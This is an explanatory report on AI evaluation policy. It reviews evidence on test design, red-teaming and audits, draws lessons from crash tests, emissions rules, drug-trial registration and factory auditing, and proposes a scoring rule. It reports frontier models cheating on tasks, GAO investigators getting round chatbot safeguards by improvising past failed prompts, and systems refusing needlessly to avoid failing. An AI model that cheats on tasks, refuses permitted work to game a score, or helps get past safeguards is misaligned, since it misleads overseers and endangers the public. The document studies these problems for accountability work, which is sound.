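Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a single scenario can contribute at most 4 percentage points. Astra's 0.8% could come from one scenario in which it cheats in a fifth of its runs, while Fable's 4.1% could come almost entirely from one in which it always cheats. Replacing one scenario might therefore reverse their order. The gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash depends much less on the choice of scenarios, because a model must cheat in at least 16 of them to average 62.8%. Google's two results show that models from the same developer can behave very differently.

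Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five leading models it tested on hacking tasks. That doesn't contradict Gray Swan's low figures, since even a model that rarely cheats will probably do so at least once in enough runs. The tasks also differed, and a model may cheat more often if it can't solve a task honestly.

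Gray Swan sells security services, so it benefits if companies worry about unsafe agents. It has also worked with OpenAI, a developer it ranks, whose system card for GPT-6 Astra reports Gray Swan's attacks on that model. Neither fact shows that the ranking is wrong, but outsiders can't easily check it because the questions are private. Non-profits have interests too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Many people in the movement worry about catastrophes caused by AI. A result is more convincing if testers with different interests reach it separately.

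### The government's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four provided information that could help someone plan an attack. Investigators triggered safeguards on every platform but got around them using common techniques. They consulted experts and did their own research to judge whether the information was viable.

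The companies chose almost none of the conditions for this test. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that GAO picked the chatbots using a survey and web-traffic data, then randomly assigned two of them to each of two scenarios. The investigators posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. They began with prepared prompts, which failed on all four platforms, and then improvised. A tester who had stopped after the prepared prompts would have reported that the safeguards worked on all four. GAO had planned to give up on a platform after 24 working hours without a result, but got one on each in less than half that time.

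OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and that three fell short of its current policy. This failure rate of 0.9% per response is compatible with GAO's result because an attacker can keep trying and combine the useful answers.

Four tests can prove that the safeguards could fail, but not how often they do. GAO replaced the platforms' names with codes, so readers can't rank them, and because it assigned scenarios randomly, no platform faced both. GAO also didn't verify every step of the plans. The companies say their products have since changed, which only a new test could confirm. The results don't contradict the red-team result for GPT-6 Astra, a later model whose testers used OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak.

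The testers with the most access had less control over what they could publish.

| Tester | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | some internal models, training processes and employees | assessors publish after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| METR | internal models and non-public evidence | METR writes the report; companies approve the disclosure of non-public evidence |
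| Gray Swan | new models as developers release them | Gray Swan publishes every result |
| GAO | individual subscriber accounts | GAO publishes its findings |

Developers can bargain over internal access because only they can provide it. Customers should therefore want tests both by evaluators with internal access and by evaluators who didn't need the developer's permission.

### Secret test questions

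Keeping questions secret makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it may also change what a score means. Dave and colleagues explored this by simulating an AI market with six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. In one version, language models make decisions for the developers, funders and regulator, while in another, every decision follows fixed rules. Each run lasts 40 simulated months.

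In the study, every benchmark score is a weighted average of six abilities, such as reasoning, coding and knowledge. Customers' satisfaction depends on the same abilities, weighted by what each group needs. The researchers measured the gap between a model's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match the benchmark. When they replaced all public benchmarks with secret ones, the gap shrank on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened on the other three (instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning). The gap widened on those same three in all ten runs with language models.

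This happened because the secret questions tested a slightly different mix of abilities. In the simulation, benchmarks as a group reward reasoning more than knowledge, so developers invest more in reasoning. In an invented example, a model scores 80 for reasoning and 60 for knowledge, and its users' satisfaction is 65. The public medical test weights knowledge at 65%, and the public coding test weights reasoning at 65%. The secret versions of both tests weight them equally.

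| | Public score | Secret score | Gap with public test | Gap with secret test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical test | 67 | 70 | 2 | 5 |
| Coding test | 73 | 70 | 8 | 5 |

The model is good at reasoning, and the secret medical test gives more credit for it, so the model's score rises even though it is no better at medicine. On the secret coding test, which gives less credit for reasoning, its score falls closer to what users experience.

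To check this explanation, the researchers ran a version in which the secret tests had the same mix of skills as the public ones. The stable pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs. So in the simulation, changing the mix mattered, and secrecy alone had no consistent effect. An evaluator could keep the questions secret but publish the mix of skills they test, and ask an outsider to check that the questions match it.

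The simulation can't prove that real secret tests behave this way. The researchers chose the benchmarks' weights, the customers' needs and the way secrecy changes the mix, and did not test whether any real benchmark shifts credit like this. The results agreed on 12 of 13 benchmarks whether language models or fixed rules made the decisions, but both versions used the same scoring system, so this agreement can't validate it. The starting benchmarks also affected some results. When they included a test of expert knowledge, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the rule-based runs. The simulation also combines memorised questions with other causes of a changed mix, so it can't show how much secrecy helps by preventing memorisation.

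Dave and colleagues say their simulation "predicts no real market" and offer it as a source of hypotheses. Someone could test this hypothesis by running the same models on public and secret versions of a real benchmark, then comparing both scores with how well the models serve people who do the kind of work the benchmark covers.

### Protecting researchers who test without an invitation

A researcher who tries to break a chatbot's safeguards looks much like an attacker. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent tests of most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal, and other researchers feared lawsuits. Researchers may respond by choosing less offensive or dangerous attacks, so the threat of a ban can make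 even an outsider's test easier for the model to pass. This evidence comes largely from the researchers' own experience and informal discussions with colleagues, so it doesn't show how common these effects are.

The paper proposes two commitments for companies. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from legal action if they act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both because a company that has promised not to sue could still interrupt a study by suspending the researcher's account.

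An attacker could pretend to be a researcher to get the same protection. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted universities or non-profits decide which accounts to protect, or offer researchers a transparent way to appeal account suspensions. Vetting researchers in advance can keep their work from being interrupted, but it may exclude people without the right connections. An appeal is open to more people, but they can use it only after a suspension has interrupted their work.

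Companies have since moved further on testing by invitation, such as OpenAI's embedded assessors, than on general protection for uninvited researchers. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still listed safe harbours among the steps developers and policymakers needed to take. These safe harbours would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and would still leave victims someone to hold liable. Experts at a Stanford-MIT-Princeton workshop also called for legal protection, according to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre.

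GAO's tests show why account protection matters. One company suspended GAO's covert account, but the investigators had already finished testing. A student who lost an account on the first day might have nothing to publish, which would make the developer's safeguards look stronger than they were.

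## What happened when other industries made tests harder

Rules that force AI developers to take harder tests are too new for there to be much evidence of their effects. Carmakers, medical researchers and factories have faced such changes for longer, and researchers have measured the effects. That was easier than evaluating AI usually is, because deaths and grams of pollution are easier to count than most harms from AI.

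### Crash tests on one side of the car

By 2012, nearly every new car in the United States earned a good rating in the main frontal crash test of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. In that test, 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. But drivers of cars with good ratings were still dying in frontal crashes, and about a quarter of the crashes that killed or seriously injured them involved only the front corner of the car. The institute therefore added a small-overlap test on the driver's side, in which the car drives at 40 miles per hour into a rigid barrier that covers 25% of its width. The impact largely misses the main front structure, so the passenger compartment absorbs much more of the energy.

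When IIHS introduced its small overlap front crash test, only about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating and 40% were rated poor. Carmakers responded by strengthening the occupant compartment, and according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), virtually every vehicle it tests now gets a good rating. Drivers of vehicles with good ratings were also 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles with poor ones. This figure covers all frontal crashes because the crash databases don't identify small-overlap ones. If small-overlap crashes caused a quarter of the deaths and the whole benefit came from them, the risk of dying in those crashes would be about 48% lower. The researchers adjusted for vehicle type and weight and for who was driving, but vehicles with good ratings are also newer on average and may be safer for other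 reasons.

*Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) reports the results of the institute running the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all of which had good ratings on the driver's side.

| Passenger-side result | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| Good | Hyundai Tucson |
| Acceptable | Buick Encore, Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 |
| Marginal | Nissan Rogue, Subaru Forester |
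| Poor | Toyota RAV4 |

The crash pushed the RAV4's structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door opened. The Forester and the CX-5 also held up much less well on the passenger's side, though they looked symmetrical even with their bumper covers off, so looking at the cars would not have revealed every weakness.

Some of the differences had nothing to do with the test. The parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals help brace the driver's side, and the gaps for the Tucson and the CR-V were small enough to be chance. But IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that the CR-V and the RAV4 both did well when the institute ran its older 40% test on the passenger's side. Countries where people drive on the left run that test on that side of the car, while only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, so carmakers had apparently strengthened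 each side for the tests run on it.

The institute had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side so that they could improve more models quickly. This was sensible because every moving car has a driver and many have no passenger. The study doesn't show that passengers were less safe than before 2012, only that many of them missed out on an improvement.

IIHS closed the gap by adding a passenger-side test in 2017. According to Mays, a writer for Cars.com, it had also considered choosing the side at random, as it did when testing roofs. Random choice would have given carmakers a reason to strengthen both sides without IIHS having to double the number of crash tests.

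Similar gaps kept appearing elsewhere. IIHS (2025) reports that it first tested automatic braking for pedestrians only in daylight. It added a night test in 2022 after finding that most systems worked poorly in the dark, when most fatal pedestrian crashes happen. The programme as a whole still seems to have greatly improved safety. IIHS (2026) estimates that improvements in five of its crash tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. The estimate assumes that no more vehicles would have earned good ratings without the tests, so it includes improvements that carmakers would have made anyway.

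To copy this approach, an AI tester would need a test that predicts harm in real use and enough time to find and close the gaps. IIHS used records of deaths and injuries to decide what to test next, and it took five years to add the passenger's side. Most harms from AI have no such records, and Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in about two months. AI testers would therefore do better to choose conditions at random from the start. A developer that knows the tester may pick any of 30 languages has a reason to make its safeguards work in all of them.

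### Emissions tests on real roads

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because the company had installed software that detected an official test and turned the emissions controls fully on only while it ran, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which are linked to heart and lung disease. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators uncovered the software after researchers at West Virginia University raised questions in 2014 about the cars' emissions on the road.

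Other carmakers' diesels also polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, usually without such software. *Assessment of Gaseous and Particulate Emissions of a Euro 6d-Temp Diesel Vehicle* (Valverde and Giechaskiel, 2020) cites evidence that diesels approved under Europe's old laboratory test emitted as much as four to seven times the limit on the road. The paper attributes a few cases to deliberate test-beating and most to carmakers tuning their engines mainly for laboratory conditions, which didn't include everything that drivers commonly meet.

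Since September 2017, new models in the European Union have also had to pass a test on public roads. Testers put a portable analyser in the car, connect it to the exhaust, and drive for 90 to 120 minutes through a set mix of urban, rural and motorway sections, at an outdoor temperature between −7 °C and 35 °C. The analyser continuously measures nitrogen oxides and particles. The car passes if its average emissions per kilometre stay below the laboratory limit multiplied by a tolerance factor, which allows for the portable equipment being less accurate. The laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides is 80 milligrams per kilometre for diesels.

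| Stage of the rules | Tolerance factor | Diesel limit on the road |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, from 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| Second stage, from 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| Third stage, from September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested 117 cars on the road since 2015, about a quarter of them predating the new rules. According to its *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), the older diesels emitted up to several grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, against laboratory limits of 0.18 or 0.08 grams. All of the roughly 90 newer cars met their limits on the road. *On-Road Emissions of Euro 6d-TEMP Vehicles* (Valverde Morales, Clairotte and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the road test forced carmakers to fit effective catalysts and particle filters.

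The centre helped to develop the test and belongs to the body that proposed the rules, so an outside check is valuable. TU Dresden (2025), a German university, used roadside measurements of passing cars across Europe between 2013 and 2023, and also concluded that real-driving tests brought diesel cars' nitrogen oxide emissions into line with the requirements. This evidence is stronger because neither the carmaker nor an official tester chose how those cars were driven.

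Some cars passed early on only because the tolerance was generous. The campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe points to a Ford Focus that emitted 119 milligrams per kilometre, which met the first on-road limit but would have failed the second.

The new test also leaves out some conditions. Suarez-Bertoa, Valverde and colleagues (2019), in *On-road emissions of passenger cars beyond the boundary conditions*, drove 19 cars in ways that the rules exclude and found up to 7.5 times as much carbon monoxide during more dynamic driving. The study doesn't show that the new test made this pollution worse, but it does show that passing is little evidence of low carbon monoxide emissions, which the on-road limits don't cover. Cleaning the particle filter also raises emissions, and testers may discard and repeat a test if the car does this on the way. Valverde and Giechaskiel's car cleaned its filter about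 every 200 kilometres, though it stayed within the on-road limits while doing so.

Europe's on-road emissions test worked because regulators had an agreed unit (milligrams per kilometre), a legal limit and an instrument that works outside the laboratory. AI evaluators have no such unit for manipulation or bad advice. They could start with failures that are easier to define, such as an agent deleting files without permission, and count them in a random sample of real sessions. The evaluator would have to choose the sample, and someone would have to protect users' privacy. Because models change so often, the counting would also have to continue after release, just as roadside instruments measure emissions from cars already in use.

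AI should be easier to fix than cars in one respect. Cars in Europe are about 11 years old on average, so dirty diesels stay on the road long after the rules change. A company that runs its model on its own servers can replace it for every customer in a day, although a developer can't recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

### Drug trials with outcomes named in advance

A medical trial may measure dozens of outcomes, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure. If researchers can choose the main outcome after seeing the results, they can pick one that went well. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly beneficial on any one outcome. With 20 independent outcomes, the chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

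A 1997 American law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers must name their outcomes in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease from before and after researchers began registering them. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) funded all the trials. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

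The later trials provide some evidence that registration caused the drop. Twelve of them found significant benefits on cardiovascular outcomes other than the main one. If researchers could have presented those as the main outcome, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) would have reported a success, almost the same as the rate before 2000. The range depends on whether the twelve include the two trials that succeeded on their main outcome.

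But the standard for success changed as well as registration. In Kaplan and Irvin's list of trials, treatments in the later trials more often had to prevent deaths, heart attacks or similar events, while many in the earlier trials only had to improve a measurement such as blood pressure or the width of an artery.

| Main outcome | Benefit, before 2000 | Benefit, 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Death, heart attack, stroke or a similar event | 7 of 14 trials | 1 of 21 trials |
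| A bodily measurement or other indirect sign | 10 of 16 trials | 1 of 4 trials |

With the same mix of outcomes as the earlier trials, the later trials would have had a success rate of about 16% instead of 8%. This estimate is rough because it depends on only four later trials of the second kind, but it suggests that the changed mix explains only a small part of the drop from 57%.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the drop. Researchers used placebos about equally often in both periods (60% and 64%), so the drop doesn't seem to come from a shift to comparing new drugs with effective older ones, which would make a benefit harder to show. Industry support can't easily explain it either, since companies helped with 23 of the 25 later trials and would presumably have preferred good results. A more plausible explanation is that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving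 less for a new treatment to add. The NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials and may have chosen questions whose answers were more uncertain.

All of the later trials were registered in advance and none of the earlier ones were, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin explicitly decline to claim that registration caused the drop. The 8% may also be unusually low. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a review of 120 very large trials, 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

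Stricter reporting may also lead doctors to give too little weight to the twelve other benefits, some of which may have been real, because nobody had named them as the main outcome. A new trial can check such a result, but large trials take years.

Registration would be easier to evade in AI. A developer can run a benchmark overnight and then register only the tests its model did well on, whereas a drug researcher can't secretly run a five-year trial before registering it. Developers would have to register before they could run the tests on the new model, or an outsider would have to withhold the questions until they had registered. The rules would also need to let developers add tests, labelled as additions, when a model turned out to have an unexpected ability.

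The test must also be able to tell good products from bad ones. *Asymmetric information in the regulation of the access to markets* (Ghislandi and Kuhn, 2016) models a drug company that decides how hard to work on a new product. In their simulations, compulsory trials make the company work harder if the trials are good enough at identifying poor drugs. A heart trial can count deaths, but an AI test may measure harm badly, and making such a test compulsory could add costs without giving developers much reason to build safer systems.

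### Auditors whom the factory didn't choose

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about $480 for an audit, though a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. Auditors evidently often skipped some measurements. They reported that 93% of factories met the limit for one air pollutant, but independent checks found that only 41% did.

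The researchers worked with the state regulator on an experiment with 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, they made four changes:

- they assigned an auditor to each factory at random;
- they paid auditors a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool;
- independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings;
- in the second year, they paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones, while keeping the average fee the same.

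Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one. The improvement therefore came largely from the new incentives, not from hiring more honest auditors.

Factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. But the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The cuts came from the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties for small violations. It issued a closure warning or ordered the factory's power cut off in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading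 was less than 1.5 times the limit.

About 30% of the factories submitted no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that those that were dirtiest under the old system were especially likely not to submit one. The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to receive bonuses for accuracy, which suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers didn't assign them at random. The experiment lasted only two years, and factories or auditors might eventually have found ways to influence the engineers who repeated the readings. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits.

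The same reforms would be harder to apply to outside evaluators of AI. Random assignment needs many auditors who can do the same job, and more than 40 firms took part in Gujarat in the first year. Few organisations can test the most advanced AI models, and some specialise in a single risk, so a random draw could assign a biology expert to test a model's hacking ability. A regulator could instead assign evaluators from a short list for each type of risk.

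AI evaluations are also harder to repeat than pollution audits. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same place, usually within a couple of weeks. An AI developer would have to keep the tested version available, and the first evaluator would have to record every setting. Otherwise, two honest evaluators could get different scores, and paying them for agreement would encourage them to copy each other's methods instead of looking for new failures. Where nobody agrees on how to measure a harm, the second team could still check whether the first ran the tests it described.

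Accurate audits would also need to carry consequences. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, and the factories most at risk of this were the ones that reduced their pollution. AI evaluators can publish a bad result, but in most cases nobody has to act on it.

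## Writing rules that reward hard tests

Europe's road test for diesels worked because the rule required a test and also set its conditions. Most current AI rules require developers to test their models or describe their tests, but let them choose the conditions.

### What present rules require

The European Union comes closest to regulating test conditions. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers the largest risks from the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control. Companies that sign it must put enough work into elicitation to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" and "match the expected use context", including the tools customers will connect to the model. They must also test safeguards "under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaks.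 The code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most risks.

This wording rules out some easy tests. A developer that expects well-funded criminals to attack its model can't rely on one attempt per question. But the developer decides which misuse actors are relevant, and the code doesn't fix the tasks, the languages or the number of attempts. The code also lets a developer skip outside evaluation if it can show, partly with "light-weight benchmarks", that the model is no riskier than an earlier safe one, so a low score can help the developer avoid a harder test. The code tries to prevent abuse by requiring state-of-the-art elicitation for those benchmarks too.

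Signing the code is voluntary, but CSET notes that regulators will presume that companies following it comply with the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

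California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates disclosure. Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of any third parties (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). The requirement covers assessments "conducted pursuant to the large frontier developer's frontier AI framework" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025). The developer writes that framework, so it also decides how hard the tests are. The American advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law lacks a robust requirement for third-party verification. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. It is due to take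 effect in January 2027.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force, although President Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It names areas of risk such as "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (Free Press Journal, 2026, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). A filter designed to stop ten known attacks could pass that audit by stopping only those ten.

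The six companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what counts as independent, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different audits. Desai's firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter definitions, but the gap is real. Brundage and colleagues propose filling it with a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, with standards that the government would have to approve. The companies will next have a chance to specify test conditions when they set their January standards.

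An order that Trump signed in June also lets the federal government examine advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). In September, a coalition wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework for these reviews (ARI, 2026), which outsiders need to judge how hard the tests are.

The US Congress has passed none of the proposals before it. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan (2026) circulated in June, includes a title on governing frontier AI. S. 3952, a Senate bill, covers voluntary standards, evaluation tools and testbeds. In December, Transformer described three stronger proposals: the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would also require approval before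 an advanced model's release.

### Naming the conditions and fixing their weights

A rule that asks for "adequate" testing lets the developer decide what is adequate. Lin and colleagues propose that anyone who compares deployed systems first write an "evaluation contract" stating which ability the comparison is about, which failures count, how many chances the system had to fail, where it is used and what it is compared with. A rule like this would require a developer to promise something more specific than that its model is safe, for example that the model refuses to help ordinary account holders with hacking, in 12 named languages and over 100 attempts.

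Officials can list only the test conditions they have thought of, and new model abilities soon make a list out of date. A law can reduce this problem by stating how to find the conditions, for example from records of use and accidents, and having a technical body write the list and revise it every year. The EU code also requires open-ended testing aimed at "identifying unexpected behaviours". A rule can set how many hours and what access testers get for this work, even though their questions can't be written in advance.

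Lists of test conditions also grow quickly. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of road and three times of day make 60 combinations, and running 300 tests of each would take 18,000 tests. The technical body should therefore merge conditions in which systems fail at similar rates.

Even with a complete list, a developer could spend nearly all its tests on the easy entries. A reference mix prevents this from improving the overall result by fixing how much each entry counts. No single mix suits every customer. A bank may need a chatbot only in English, while a hospital may need one that works in 20 languages. The official mix should therefore be a default for comparing systems, which buyers can replace with their own. Whoever sets it should do so before seeing the results, because afterwards developers will know which weights to lobby for. If two plausible mixes rank the systems differently, the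 regulator should publish both rankings.

### Results for each condition, registered in advance

Buyers can apply their own weights only if they have a result for each condition. The EU code similarly requires developers to report how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how the scores vary between settings, and to include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random sampling prevents developers from picking the most flattering examples. But the report goes to the AI Office, so buyers may never see it.

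Publishing full test results could help attackers. If a table shows that a model's safeguards fail on 1% of requests in most languages and 12% in one, attackers will use that language. Developers can deal with this by giving regulators the full table immediately and publishing the sensitive rows after fixing the problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar division, with redacted reports for the public and full ones for boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Developers have much less reason to keep ordinary reliability results secret, such as how often a model misreads an invoice.

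The code also requires developers to report "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". This forbids selective reporting, but the AI Office can't tell what is missing unless it knows which tests the developer ran. If developers had to register their tests before running them, as medical researchers do, the office would have a list to check the report against.

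The duty to register should cover only tests that support a public claim or a decision to release a model, because developers run many tests every day and can't file a form for each. To stop developers from secretly practicing on the questions before they register, an outside body could keep the questions on its own server and log how many times each developer tried them.

### Missing results and untested uses

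Buyers should be suspicious of missing results, but many receivers in the experiment by Jin and colleagues weren't suspicious enough. A rule can correct this by giving every untested condition a bad score. Under a mild version in the EU code, a developer that can't find a qualified outside evaluator, despite searching early, must take into account "the potential additional uncertainty" when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

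When a developer skips a test, its customers face the same uncertainty whatever the reason. A bad score is therefore justified even if the test was dangerous or too expensive, though it may seem unfair to the developer. The developer can narrow its claim instead. If it doesn't offer its car for use in snow, performance in snow shouldn't count toward the car's score.

The next step is to allow an AI system to be used only in the conditions in which it was tested, so that passing each hard test opens a new market to its developer. California can already restrict where, how fast and in what weather driverless cars operate. Brundage and colleagues would similarly attach conditions to an audit's findings, and the findings would lapse when those conditions no longer held.

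Such limits are harder to apply to a chatbot. People switch languages mid-conversation, and a ban on untested languages would cut off speakers of small languages, who may find even a mediocre model useful. A rule could instead restrict high-stakes uses. For example, a company could let anyone chat in Amharic but could not sell the model as an Amharic medical assistant until it had tested the model for that use.

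### Failures found and fixed in testing

If failing a hard test harms a developer more than not running it, the developer will avoid the test, just as forced disclosure can deter testing. A regulator could therefore promise not to penalise a developer for failures that it finds before release and then reports and fixes.

A careless developer might abuse this promise by reporting a fault, making a cosmetic change and claiming protection when the fault later hurts someone. The promise should therefore cover only failures in the test, not harm in use, and it shouldn't cover failures the developer hid. Someone other than the developer should check the fix on new cases.

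Companies that sign the EU code can't take "legal or technical retaliation" against independent evaluators who follow its conditions, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. These protections are close to the safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but they don't cover a developer that finds faults in its own models.

### A scoring rule

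The following rule is an illustration, not one that any regulator uses. It combines a reference mix, separate results for each condition and a bad score for missing results:

score = 0.7 × (upper limit in easy conditions) + 0.3 × (upper limit in hard conditions)

A lower score is better. Each upper limit is the highest failure rate that the results leave plausible, at 95% confidence. If a system fails with probability p on each independent test, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n tests in a row. The limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

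limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the limit is about 0.003. The same formula gave the 740,000 crash-free miles a car needs to show it crashes no more often than human drivers. If a developer runs no tests, the limit is 1, because nothing rules out a failure rate of 100%. When there are failures, a standard calculation for proportions gives the limit.

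| Tests | Easy limit | Hard limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 easy, no failures | 0.003 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 970 easy, no failures; 30 hard, 3 failures | 0.003 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 500 easy, no failures; 500 hard, 50 failures | 0.006 | 0.125 | 0.04 |
| 500 easy, 500 hard, no failures | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

A developer that runs only easy tests can't score below 0.30, however many it runs. Moving half of its 1,000 tests to hard conditions improves its score to 0.04, even though the system fails 50 times. Running just 30 hard tests gives most of this improvement. If the developer then fixed the faults and the system passed 500 new hard tests, the score would improve further, to 0.006.

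The rule rewards information so strongly that a system failing 490 of its 500 hard tests would still score slightly better than one with no hard tests. It therefore can't be the only requirement for approval, and a regulator should also set a maximum failure rate for each test condition.

A limit of 1 for untested conditions is harsher than necessary. The developer with 50 failures gains from hard testing as long as the value for untested conditions is above about 0.13. If the regulator set it at 0.05, the developer would score 0.017 by running 1,000 easy tests and 0.04 by splitting the tests between easy and hard conditions, so it would avoid the hard ones. The value must be higher than the limit developers expect to get by testing. Setting it is difficult for a new kind of system, and a value that is too high is safer than one that is too low.

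### How developers could game the score

A developer could pick the mildest cases that count as hard. Suppose half of the hard cases are mild, with a 2% failure rate, and half are severe, with an 18% rate. If the developer tests only mild cases and the system fails 10 of 500, the score falls from 0.04 to 0.014 even though the system has not improved. An outsider should therefore draw the test cases at random from all the hard cases.

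Developers can also get a good score by running near-identical tests. Passing one test gives an upper limit of 0.95 on the failure rate. Passing 500 trivial variations of it appears to lower the limit to 0.006, although the developer has learned little more. The formula assumes independent tests, so someone has to check that the tests really differ.

A developer could game the results by repeating the whole set of tests and publishing only the luckiest run, as with leaderboard variants. Registration prevents this only if every registered run counts. A developer could also patch its system for the exact cases it failed and rerun them, so fixes need to be tested on new cases.

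A system can also avoid failing by refusing to work, like a self-driving car that parks whenever it rains. The rule should therefore count needless refusals as a separate kind of failure, as SecureBio did with GPT-6 Astra.

Attackers choose their own conditions, so a security score should use the worst limit for any plausible attack instead of a fixed-weight average.

### Contracts, journals and leaderboards

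Customers can require hard tests without waiting for a law. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. A hospital could go further by setting all bidders a test that reflects its own mix of patients and languages, and scoring any missing result as a failure. A large customer can insist on this more easily than a small clinic, but clinics could use the same published terms. Desai thinks executives who buy AI should ask who did an assessment, which safeguards they examined and what they left out.

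Contracts can also require new tests after the sale. Desai describes a joint offering from AICPA, the American accountants' body, and AIUC that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly testing may still be too slow for a model that changes every two months.

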